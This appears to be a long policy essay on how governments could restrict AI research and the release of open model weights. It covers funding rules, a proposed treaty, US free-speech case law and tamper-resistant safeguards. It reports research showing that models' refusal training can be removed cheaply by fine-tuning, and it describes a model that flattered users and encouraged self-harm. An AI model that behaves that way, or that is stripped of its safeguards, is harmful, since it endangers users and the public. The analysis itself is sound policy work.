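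The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" work, meaning research that could seriously damage society by, for example, making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment. Scientists who apply for federal money must state in writing whether their project might qualify. An independent board reviews borderline projects and can audit up to a quarter of the applications from scientists who said theirs did not qualify. Violators can lose their current funding and be barred from more for up to five years. A university that takes federal life-science money must also report relevant work that other funders pay for. Controls on publication are weak, since the government only invites journals to consider stricter review.

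This would be a practical way to regulate AI research at universities, many of which depend on federal grants. It would have much less force against a privately funded company, and according to the biology policy itself, stopping all such research would take new legislation. The policy also doesn't prohibit AI or other purely computational work, including software that designs new biological agents, unless a listed foreign country, institution or person is involved.

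### The American default of open research

These controls are exceptions to a policy of openness. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel found that universities and open scientific communication played only a minor part in the transfer of American technology to the Soviet Union. President Reagan responded in 1985 with *National Security Decision Directive 189*, which says the products of fundamental research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Fundamental research means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, as opposed to a company's proprietary development. If national security requires control, the government is supposed to classify the work formally instead of pressing researchers to keep quiet.

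Later administrations kept Reagan's directive, NSDD 189. National security adviser Rice (2001) confirmed in *Condoleezza Rice Letter on NSDD 189* that it remained in effect, and Aftergood (2010) reported in *DoD Affirms Policy on Open Research* that the Defense Department had again made classification the only permissible control on fundamental research. But a president can replace the directive, and it allows restrictions that Congress has written into law. Soon after Reagan signed it, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* warned that its wording left a loophole.

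Classification, the directive's preferred tool, has a serious gap for AI. The government can normally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so a privately funded lab's paper on a cheaper training method would usually be out of reach. To keep that paper secret, Congress would probably have to create something like the "born secret" category for AI, and the law would immediately face a free-speech challenge.

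### A treaty against AI research

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a worldwide restriction of roughly that kind. The institute wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until people know how to do it safely. Its draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. These thresholds are low enough to cover universities. The treaty would prohibit new runs the size of Olmo 3 32B or Apertus 70B, and the largest distilled Apertus model, at 2 × 10^22 FLOP, would need approval.

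The treaty would also restrict research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. This would include research on better AI chips and on decentralized training methods that could let developers avoid monitored data centers. An international body would sort restricted work into "controlled" research, which governments would monitor, and "prohibited" research, which they would have to prevent. Countries could not allow people to fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Research on specific applications such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis would stay legal.

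Scher and colleagues argue that limits on computing would not be enough, because methods that need less computing would gradually defeat them. Their figures suggest this would happen quickly. If the computing needed falls by a factor of three each year, after a little over four years a developer could do with 10^22 FLOP what takes 10^24 today. They estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week, and the treaty would let people own that many without supervision. So a treaty that capped computing for decades would need either research limits or increasingly intrusive monitoring of small computers.

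Enforcement is a weaker part of the proposal. Scher and colleagues think it feasible because few people do this work. They count roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical, and about 70,000 attendees at the main conferences. Governments would interview researchers, track where they worked, place auditors in some organizations and reward whistleblowers. But these numbers describe the people who advance the field today, using large clusters of chips. If useful experiments no longer needed such clusters, the relevant group would be closer to the tens of millions of people who, by the same estimates, may have basic technical knowledge of AI. The draft also assumes that existing AI systems can't do much of the research themselves, and governments will learn less from watching researchers as AI gets better at it.

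The line between permitted and prohibited research would also be hard to draw. For example, a team working on protein models might find a way to train any model with half the computing power. The treaty would encourage the project but might prohibit its main result. The draft gives the international body power to answer researchers' questions and redraw the categories, much as American officials do for nuclear secrets. Researchers would need those rulings constantly, often before they knew what they would find.

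A government could abuse the power to monitor scientists and suppress papers. Scher and colleagues accept this, but argue that a few people in control of a superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom, and that narrow legal powers and international oversight would reduce the danger of abuse. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea", but defend it here because they think even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify it. Someone who shares that view and doubts that safety research will catch up in time has good reason to consider research limits. Rules on testing and release could reduce much of the risk of criminals misusing published models, so someone worried mainly about that risk has far less reason to ban papers.

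Scher and colleagues suggest that countries could start with domestic rules on publication and funding, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. In the United States, the easiest first step would be grant conditions like those in biology. But these would bind universities first, and the companies that train the largest models could keep developing cheaper methods with their own money.

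## Is publishing model weights protected speech?

No American court has decided whether publishing model weights is protected speech. Several legal scholars argue that it isn't, and a 2026 appeals court ruling on computer code makes courts somewhat more likely to agree. If courts did treat weights as speech, they would probably still uphold a duty to test models before release, but probably not a flat ban on releasing weights.

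### How American courts judge limits on speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution stops the government from "abridging the freedom of speech". Before applying it, a court may have to decide whether an activity counts as speech, a question lawyers call coverage. Selling cars doesn't count, so the First Amendment is no obstacle to licensing car dealers. If the activity is covered, the government can still restrict it but has to justify the restriction, and some kinds of restriction are much harder to justify than others.

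A content-based rule, such as a ban on articles about drugs, singles out speech for its topic or message. Courts apply strict scrutiny to such a rule, presuming it is unconstitutional unless the government proves that it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A content-neutral rule, such as a limit on loudspeakers at night, applies regardless of what the speaker says. Under intermediate scrutiny, this kind of rule must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden much more speech than necessary.

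In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court noted that a rule can also be content-based if it defines the speech by its function or purpose. Under that test, a law that covers every model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP looks content-neutral, but a law that covers models able to explain how to make a pathogen may not, even though it is much closer to what the public is worried about.

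Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. The classic kind is an order not to publish something. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop the *New York Times* from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. According to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), the usual test comes from that case and allows such an order only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". The other kind of prior restraint is a licensing system, which courts sometimes allow if it has enough procedural safeguards.

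### The cases on dangerous information and code

*United States v. Progressive* is a rare case in which a court blocked an article before publication. In 1979 *The Progressive* magazine planned to print an article that supposedly explained how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal district court in Wisconsin ordered it not to, reasoning that a nuclear war would end free speech. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. No higher court reviewed the order, so it doesn't bind other courts.

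Around 2000, three federal appeals courts considered whether computer code is speech. Judge Krause (2026) reexamined all three decisions in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, when the question reached a fourth court. Those earlier decisions depend partly on the difference between source code, which programmers write and read, and object code, the machine version that a computer runs.

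In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a doctoral student, but export rules required a license. The Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. The court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew its opinion. The government settled before the rehearing and let Bernstein post the work, according to *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024). The opinion therefore has no legal force, although other courts still cite it.

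*Junger v. Daley* (2000) involved the same export rules and a professor who wanted to post encryption code online. The Sixth Circuit went further than the Ninth and held that the First Amendment protects all source code. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. It chose intermediate scrutiny as the standard and sent the case back to the lower court without ruling on whether the export rules met it. *Junger* is still binding in the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee.

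The defendant in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) had posted the source and object code of a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that both could be speech between programmers, but upheld the law against distributing such programs. It reasoned that the law targeted what the code made a computer do, and that this function was not speech. *Corley* still binds federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont.

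Amazon and Ai2 are in Washington state, and most of the large closed developers are in California. Both states are in the Ninth Circuit. If one of these developers sued there, the judge would have no binding precedent on whether code, let alone model weights, is protected speech, because *Bernstein* was withdrawn.

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns on a 3D printer, including an untraceable plastic pistol. The company settled an earlier dispute with the federal government, but, as *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts, New Jersey's attorney general ordered it to stop publishing the files in 2018. The state then made it a crime to give people in New Jersey files that can program a printer to make a gun, unless they have a gun manufacturer's license. The company sued. After years of dispute over whether the case belonged in Texas or New Jersey, the Third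 Circuit ruled against the company on February 12, 2026.

Writing for a unanimous panel, Krause held that code can be speech but that purely functional code is not covered. Anyone claiming protection must show that the particular use of the code expresses something. Courts should consider the kind of code, who is communicating with whom, how and why people use the code, and what it conveys. The panel rejected *Junger*'s comparison of code to a musical score because a score has no purely functional use. Defense Distributed lost because it gave too little detail in its complaint about what the files were and how people used them, and had turned down a chance to add more. The court therefore did not decide whether files for printing guns are speech.

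Both sides of the AI debate can use this ruling. It puts the burden on the publisher, but Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reads it as improving technology companies' chances when their code is expressive. The ruling may not be final, because Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code automatically or only with further evidence of expression. According to the docket of *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), New Jersey waived its right to respond, but the Court requested a response anyway. Such a request usually means at least one justice is interested. New Jersey filed its brief on November 25, and by early December the Court had not said whether it would take the case.

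In *TikTok v. Garland*, the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it effectively banned in the United States. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. It called the law content-neutral because Congress wanted to keep China from collecting data on 170 million Americans, whatever videos they watched. The law passed intermediate scrutiny even though nobody had shown that China had used its access to the data. The Court gave substantial weight to Congress's prediction that it might.

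That deference would help a government defend AI rules, because much of the harm they address is also predicted. But the Court stressed that its ruling was narrow, and the analogy is imperfect. TikTok's data collection is separate from the content of its videos, while a model that teaches someone to make a pathogen does so through the content of its answers. Justice Gorsuch had serious doubts that even the TikTok law was content-neutral.

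The opinion also notes that foreign organizations have no First Amendment rights when they operate abroad. So Moonshot could not claim protection for uploading Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, but an American might be able to claim protection for downloading it. The Supreme Court has long recognized a right to receive information, and in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) it applied that right to foreign political propaganda sent by mail.

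### The case against treating weights as speech

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that weights are mainly instructions to a machine. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the short program that defines a small model, but even an expert learns nothing from reading the list of numbers that make up its weights. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, likewise describe sharing weights as conduct instead of speech. Even the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), which supports open models, told the Commerce Department that weights are "not directly human-readable" (CDT, 2024).

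Rozenshtein argues that model weights don't become speech just because a researcher can learn something by studying them. The argument draws on an article by the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who points out that handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that doesn't make padlocks speech. Krause relied on the same article to reject the idea that all code is speech.

Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, which they compare to object code. In *Bernstein*, the Ninth Circuit expressed no opinion on object code because it had no evidence on how people used it, although Mark and Scher say it refused protection. The Second Circuit later treated object code as covered by the First Amendment in *Corley*. Comparing weights to object code is still reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether publishing them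 is protected.

All these arguments depend on the premise that a court should look at the published file itself and ask whether people use it to communicate with each other. If a court looked instead at what people can say or learn by running the file, it would matter much less that nobody can read the weights.

### The case for treating weights as speech

CDT and Mozilla argued in 2024 that export controls on weights could "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue" (quoted in Rozenshtein). Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) also argued that the First Amendment limits restrictions on open models. As an example of research that needs weights, CDT cites scientists studying racial bias in language models, who could not run all their tests on GPT-4 because OpenAI revealed only part of the information they needed. This argument depends on the premise that a file can communicate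 when people study it with software, as they would a large scientific dataset. Rozenshtein replies that most people use weights to run a model, not to study it.

Under the Third Circuit's approach, that premise might hold for some publishers and fail for others. Ai2's fully open releases of OLMo look a lot like scientific communication. Amazon released Ergo to meet customer demand, and a court could easily treat that as distributing a product. A test based on use and purpose allows the First Amendment to protect one file of numbers and not another that could do the same harm, though that would be an odd result.

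Publishing weights might also be protected because of what models produce. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) contends that AI output is expressive and that the public has a right to receive it. If so, banning the file that produces the output would burden speech even though nobody reads the file. Rozenshtein accepts part of this argument, noting that the government couldn't ban a video game merely because its object code is unreadable. But he thinks most people don't need weights because they can use closed models or cloud services.

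This seems to be the best argument for publishers because it works even if people can't read weights. It depends on two premises. The first is that AI output is speech, which one of the first judges to face the question doubted. The second is that access through a company is a poor substitute for having the model, which is truer for some users than for others. A journalist who wants to keep sources private gains a lot from running a model without sending questions to anyone, while someone drafting birthday invitations gains very little.

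Özden (2026) argues in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make* that Anthropic expresses its own values when it trains Claude on a written set of principles. The argument draws on *303 Creative*, in which the Supreme Court ruled that a web designer could refuse to make wedding websites for gay couples, because custom websites express values. It assumes that Anthropic's choices remain expression once they are built into a model. Even if they do, the argument works better against an order to change a model's values than against a rule on whether anyone may download it, especially since users can strip out those values afterwards.

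Some supporters of the speech argument want better test cases. Dean Ball, quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, urged lawyers to move beyond the slogan "code is speech" and look for facts showing that making, distributing and using frontier AI is expression.

### Four possible rules

If weights are not speech, each of the four rules below should survive a First Amendment challenge as long as it doesn't burden anyone else's speech. The table ranks the rules from most to least vulnerable, assuming weights are speech. No court has reviewed any of them, so the ranking is a judgment based on the cases above.

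| Rule | Likely treatment if weights are speech | Outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Flat ban on releasing weights | Intermediate scrutiny if based on size, strict if based on content | Poor |
| License before release | Prior restraint | Fair, with strong safeguards |
| Limit on training compute | Intermediate scrutiny at most | Good if the limit is high |
| Duty to test before release | Probably intermediate scrutiny; reporting may be compelled speech | Good |

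A ban on publishing the weights of any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would be simple and arguably content-neutral. But it would cover harmless models as well as dangerous ones, so it could easily burden much more speech than necessary. Limiting the ban to models that can help make biological weapons would avoid that problem, but the ban would then look content-based and so face strict scrutiny.

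Mark and Scher think the government could still win under strict scrutiny. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution. The government did not have to show that the training would lead to an imminent attack. But the activists in *Holder* wanted to work directly with those groups, and the Court stressed that they remained free to speak independently. Someone who publishes weights for everyone is much further removed from any terrorist group than those activists were.

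If weights are speech, the MONITOR Act's requirement of approval before release would be a classic prior restraint. The leading case on how such a system can be constitutional is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). A Baltimore theater owner showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censorship board. The Supreme Court struck down the system because the board could block a film for a long time while the exhibitor challenged the decision in court.

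Under *Freedman*, a censor must quickly either issue the license or go to court. Any restraint before the court rules must be brief and only preserve the existing situation. The court must also rule promptly, and the government must prove that it may suppress the material. Other cases require the law to give officials clear standards, so that they can't refuse a license because they dislike the applicant.

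For AI, a law could give the regulator 30 days to test a model like Ergo, after which Amazon could publish it unless the government had asked a judge to stop it. Mistral's preview lasted about three weeks, so a month of testing isn't absurd, although no court has said whether a month is prompt enough for a frontier model. The MONITOR Act would need such a deadline, because otherwise an agency could block a model by doing nothing. A court might also insist on much earlier judicial review of the 90-day emergency orders in the July FRONTIER Act.

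The burden of proof is harder to reconcile with AI safety. Mark and Scher want companies to demonstrate that a model is safe, as drug companies do for medicines, but they also list a requirement that the government justify any refusal. These requirements conflict when the evidence is unclear. A drug regulator can reject a medicine because nobody knows whether it is safe, but under *Freedman* that uncertainty would normally count against the government.

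A government could try to avoid these requirements by arguing that its license is content-neutral. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court did not require the full *Freedman* procedures for permits to hold large events in a park, though officials still needed clear standards. A license triggered by training FLOP resembles a park permit, but less so if officials refuse it because of the answers the model can give.

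In June 2026 the Commerce Department came close to running a licensing system without such safeguards when it sent Anthropic a letter requiring export licenses for two of its models. Anthropic withdrew both worldwide. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks export law fits weights better than it fits remote access to a model, but wants Congress to supply proper standards and a defined process. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represented Bernstein, sees the same free-speech problem as in the 1990s but accepts that serious cybersecurity risks may justify limited rules.

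The export rules contain an exception for widely disseminated software. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes this exception as a way of writing First Amendment values into the regulations. In a suit filed that month, the company Legion Legaltech argued that the two models were "informational materials", which a related sanctions law protects. But the order concerned closed models, so even a ruling for Legion Legaltech might not settle how the law treats a publisher that releases weights.

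A cap on training compute applies before there is anything to publish, and it covers every model above the limit regardless of what the model will output. A court could therefore treat it as a rule about using computers. In the TikTok case, the justices hesitated to call a rule on corporate ownership a direct regulation of speech, and a compute cap seems at least as far removed from speech.

Regulating the materials of speech can still violate the First Amendment. In *Minneapolis Star* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. A developer could argue that computing power is to a language model what ink is to a newspaper. The government's best answer is that its limit targets dangerous abilities and leaves plenty of room for other models. That answer is plausible for a cap well above today's largest training runs, but much less so for the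 10^24 FLOP ceiling in the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues.

If a law requires publishers to test a model before release but lets them release it whatever the results, it delays publication but doesn't prevent it. The burden on speech is small and the safety interest is obvious. If the model has to pass the tests, the requirement becomes a license and needs the *Freedman* safeguards. The SAFE Act draft would create such a license, because models would have to meet federal standards.

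A duty to report test results may be easier to challenge than a duty to test, because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. xAI has sued over AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish information about their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law but thought xAI might have "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to LawAI, a legal research institute. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. A confidential report to a regulator would probably be easier to defend than a public one, especially if it contained only factual test results.

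None of these rules applies to research papers, which have much stronger protection than weights. An order to keep a training method secret would be a classic prior restraint. Mark and Scher doubt that speculative risks would justify one, even a risk of human extinction, because *Progressive* involved a weapon whose effects were well known. A ban that also covered training code would face a challenge under *Junger* in the Sixth Circuit. Congress could therefore have more success restricting Ai2's weights than the code and papers that explain how to produce them.

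### How European law differs

European courts might accept more readily that publishing weights is expression, but they also give governments more room to restrict expression. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information. In *Autronic v. Switzerland* (1990), a case about a satellite dish, the European Court of Human Rights held that this freedom covers the means of transmitting information as well as its content. A publisher could build on that ruling without claiming that anyone reads weights. Neither that court nor the EU's Court of Justice appears to have ruled on whether publishing weights is protected expression.

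Article 10 also lists reasons for limiting expression, including national security and public safety. A restriction must have a basis in law and be necessary in a democratic society. In practice, judges weigh its benefits against the harm to expression rather than starting from the American categories of strict and intermediate scrutiny. Prior restraints are allowed but need especially careful review. In *Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991), the Strasbourg court accepted an order that stopped newspapers from printing a former spy's revelations, but only until the book containing them came out in the United States. By the same reasoning, a European ban on a model would be hard to justify once the weights were freely available elsewhere.

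Universities have an additional argument in the EU because Article 13 of its Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific research and academic freedom separately from expression. The Court of Justice relied on that article in 2020 when it ruled against a Hungarian law that had forced Central European University to move most of its teaching out of Budapest. This right could help a university more than Mistral, although the Charter allows proportionate limits on it. A duty to test the largest models would probably be proportionate even for a university, but a ban on publishing a model that had passed its tests would be much harder to defend.

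## Can the release of a model be stopped, delayed or undone?

A government can stop or delay a release while the developer still has the only copy of the weights. Once the weights are public, the government can make the model harder to find and riskier for businesses to use, but it can't get the copies back. Training safeguards into the weights doesn't solve this, because people who have the weights can remove the safeguards, sometimes for less than $100.

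### Where a rule could act

A regulator could step in at five points between the end of training and everyday use.

| Point of control | Who must comply | How many | What a government can achieve there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the company | Developer | One per model | Testing, protection against theft, changes to training |
| Release decision | Publisher, usually the developer | One per model | Stopping or delaying publication |
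| Hosting site | Hugging Face and similar repositories | A few large ones, but anyone can set up another | Removing the easiest download |
| Cloud provider | Companies that run the model for others | Many, but fewer for the largest models | Ending most commercial use |
| User | Anyone with a copy | Possibly millions | Punishing harmful use |

Officials are in the strongest position before a model's weights are published, but without a binding rule they can only observe the release. Moonshot opened Kimi K3, which it later developed into K3.1 Pro, to users on July 16, 2026 and promised to release the weights by July 27. Two government testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined it in between and published a *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

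In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for the best earlier open-weight model and step 28.5 for the leading American models, TechInformed reported. The agencies concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access. Its safeguards did not block such work, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Eleven days were enough for a useful test, but neither agency could hold the weights back. Moonshot published them as promised, under a restrictive license, *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reported.

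After publication, a regulator can still act through cloud companies when a model is too big for most people to run themselves. Just holding Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes of weights in memory takes 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each (1,400 ÷ 80 = 17.5). But Forkast points out that an organization with its own chips could run K3 offline, and no provider would know. Acting through cloud companies also doesn't work for small models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that the larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip, and the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

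Users are the hardest to control. Governments mostly have to rely on laws against harms such as hacking or fraud, and those laws don't take the model away. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

### What a takedown can and can't do

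In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI was able to restore the previous version because people used the model through its servers. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. OpenAI could delete its download page, but it cannot delete or repair other people's copies. A corrected version would help only those who chose to install it.

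An order to take a model down can still reduce its use. Suppose an American court ordered Hugging Face to remove Kimi K3.1 Pro. New users would have to find the file somewhere else and trust that nobody had tampered with it. If the order also covered cloud companies, they would stop offering the model, and most American businesses would stop building products on it. Casual misuse would probably fall as well. But a criminal group or foreign intelligence service that already had the file could keep using it. The order would work best in the first hours after release, before many people had copied the weights.

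A takedown would also have to cover altered versions. A hosting site can recognize an exact copy automatically, but retraining the model even slightly produces a different file. Hugging Face already had more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues. Casper and colleagues say that such platforms can struggle to find and remove models that break their own rules. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel count thousands of versions on Hugging Face whose safeguards have been deliberately removed. Researchers are developing ways to tell from the weights alone whether one model descends from another. A regulator would need a method like this to enforce a takedown against altered versions.

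Developers could also try to let people run a model without giving them a complete copy. For example, they could keep part of the model on their own servers, tie the model to approved hardware, or encrypt it. Casper and colleagues discuss all three as steps before a full release, but none looks ready for frontier models. Splitting a model slows it down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. Existing encryption methods can handle models with tens of millions of weights, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion.

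### Safeguards that stay in the weights

If nobody can recall a model, the next best option would be a model that stays safe no matter who runs it. Its safeguards have to be in the weights, because users can switch off separate programs that filter inputs and outputs. The safeguards also have to be tamper-resistant, meaning that removing them takes a lot of money, skill or data.

The usual safeguard is to train a finished model to refuse harmful requests. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this training withstands tampering in 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defenses against it. The study tried nine kinds of tampering on each model and scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 (safe) to 1 (fully harmful). It counted a result only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, since a model too damaged to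 be useful poses little threat. For every model, at least one kind of tampering produced a score above 0.74.

According to Casper and colleagues, inventors of new defenses commonly claim that their defenses survive retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when other researchers attack the same defenses, the best last for only several hundred training steps. A regulator should therefore not accept a publisher's own tests as proof that a safeguard will last.

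**Leaving dangerous knowledge out.** In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning about biological weapons by removing related documents from their training data. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text, and filtered the data for some of them. A program searched every document for suspicious terms and flagged about 8% of those in the main training stage. The strictest filter removed every flagged document. A milder version used a small language model to recheck the flagged documents in the final training stage and kept the harmless ones, which cut the share removed at that stage from about 9% to 5%. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

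The filtered models did much worse on questions about weapons-related biology, and on one version of the test they did no better than chance. Their general knowledge did not decline. The team then tried to teach them the missing material with 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training.

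The experiment has important limits. The questions tested factual knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to make a weapon. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when a researcher supplied it, as a search tool might, and no defense in the study withstood retraining combined with supplied information. The models were also small, and training one took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP by the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, or roughly a thousandth of the estimate for Mistral Large 4.

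Later research suggests that filtering has more effect on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and word fragments from the training data instead of whole documents. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, filtering made training about 7,000 times less efficient at producing the unwanted ability. Filtering also withstood attacks ten times better than a leading method for making a trained model "unlearn" something.

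A safeguard that is ten times better than the alternatives can still be cheap to remove. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing. Their own experiments used specialized biology models with up to 3 billion weights, trained without data on viral proteins. The filtering made the models worse at predicting how viral proteins behave, and the effect again grew with model size. Further training on the missing data restored the lost performance for no more than about $80, even for the largest model.

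These estimates assume that the attacker has the right data and knows how to train a model. Filtering is therefore most useful when the missing knowledge is hard to find. It might stop an amateur who can't train models, but probably not a competent biologist working with an engineer. It would no longer stop anyone once someone had published a copy with that knowledge restored.

**Moonshot's attempt with hacking.** Moonshot's removal of hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro was a similar attempt on a much larger model. The company compared the released model with a version trained without those cuts. Constantin reports the results of Moonshot's test on exploiting real software flaws:

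| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% for the uncut version to 19% for the released one, but they removed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. People who wanted a stronger hacking model could already download DeepSeek's. Hacking may be especially hard to filter out because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming and with defending software.

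The cuts may also be easier to reverse than those in *Deep Ignorance*. Kimi describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training on top. The cuts seem to have affected only this later training, so they would not have removed anything K3 had already learned. Moonshot's results don't show how much retraining it would take to bring the score back to 90.5%.

A rule requiring filtering would have to apply before training starts. If a regulator found dangerous knowledge in a finished model, the developer might have to retrain it from scratch, which could take months for a frontier model. Rules inside the company also matter, even when the public model is weaker. If Moonshot kept the uncut version of K3.1 Pro, for example, a thief who stole it would get the hacking ability that Moonshot had decided not to publish.

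### A ban, a license, a delay or a test

Since regulators can't rely on safeguards in the weights, they have to decide which models may be released, and when. Suppose Amazon trains a successor to Ergo that is much better at exploiting software flaws, and wants to publish it.

Under a **ban** on publishing models above a certain size or ability, Amazon could sell access to the model but never release the weights. This is the simplest rule to enforce, because officials only have to decide whether the model exceeds the limit. It would also block many harmless models, which is one reason it is the least likely rule to survive a free-speech challenge in America. A ban would become pointless once comparable weights were freely available elsewhere.

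If publishing required a **license**, Amazon would need the government's approval before releasing a model, and the government could weigh that model's benefits and risks. Commey notes that OpenAI supported licensing or registration for the most capable models in its 2023 Senate testimony. The usual sanction is to revoke the license, which is how a city can shut down a dangerous restaurant. But revoking Amazon's license after it published a model's weights wouldn't stop people from using existing copies, so the threat would only affect Amazon's next model.

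A **compulsory delay** would make Amazon wait a fixed time after the release of a closed model with similar abilities before publishing its own. If the period were six months and the closed model came out on March 1, Amazon could publish on September 1. In the meantime, software companies could use the closed model to find and fix flaws in their products. The delay would not hold back a publisher already six months behind.

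Whether the time helps depends on how fast defenders work. In Commey's model, a head start succeeds if defenders have their protection in place before attackers get an equivalent model some other way and before the weights come out. If defenders finish at an average rate of μ times a year, attackers find a substitute at a rate of λ, and the delay lasts τ years, the chance of success is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

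In Commey's illustrative example, defenders need about five months on average (μ = 2.5) and attackers need about a year (λ = 0.95). A six-month delay then works about 60% of the time, but a delay of twelve days, the gap between the announcement of Kimi K3.1 Pro and the release of its weights, would work only 8% of the time. If defenders need two years and attackers three months, even a one-year delay works only 11% of the time. The formula assumes that defenders get access at the start, so a delay would achieve much less if nobody outside the company could use the model during it.

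Regulators would also have to define "similar abilities", because Amazon's model might match a closed model at programming but be better at biology. If it were ahead of every closed model, the waiting period would never begin, unless the law set a default date. Closed developers could also postpone their open-weight competitors' releases by holding back their own. A delay doesn't make a model safer, so if Amazon's model could help an amateur make a pathogen, the public would still get the model in September.

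**Conditional release** would let Amazon publish the model if it passed certain tests. OpenAI did this voluntarily with gpt-oss. In July 2025 it postponed the release for more testing, and it trained the model to carry out malicious tasks to find out how dangerous it could become. It concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, and published it. As far as Casper and colleagues know, no other frontier open-weight developer had reported such a test before release. According to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

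The Chinese safety organization Concordia AI and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) have proposed a more systematic version. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) sorts models into three zones. A developer would publish a "green" model in full, limit or stage access to a "yellow" one, and hold back a "red" one. The developer would have to judge the model by what a well-funded attacker could turn it into, so an open-weight model would count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. It gave the model to selected security partners, then opened wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety tests. The framework is voluntary, and Z.AI decides for itself when its tests are good enough, but a law could give that decision to a regulator.

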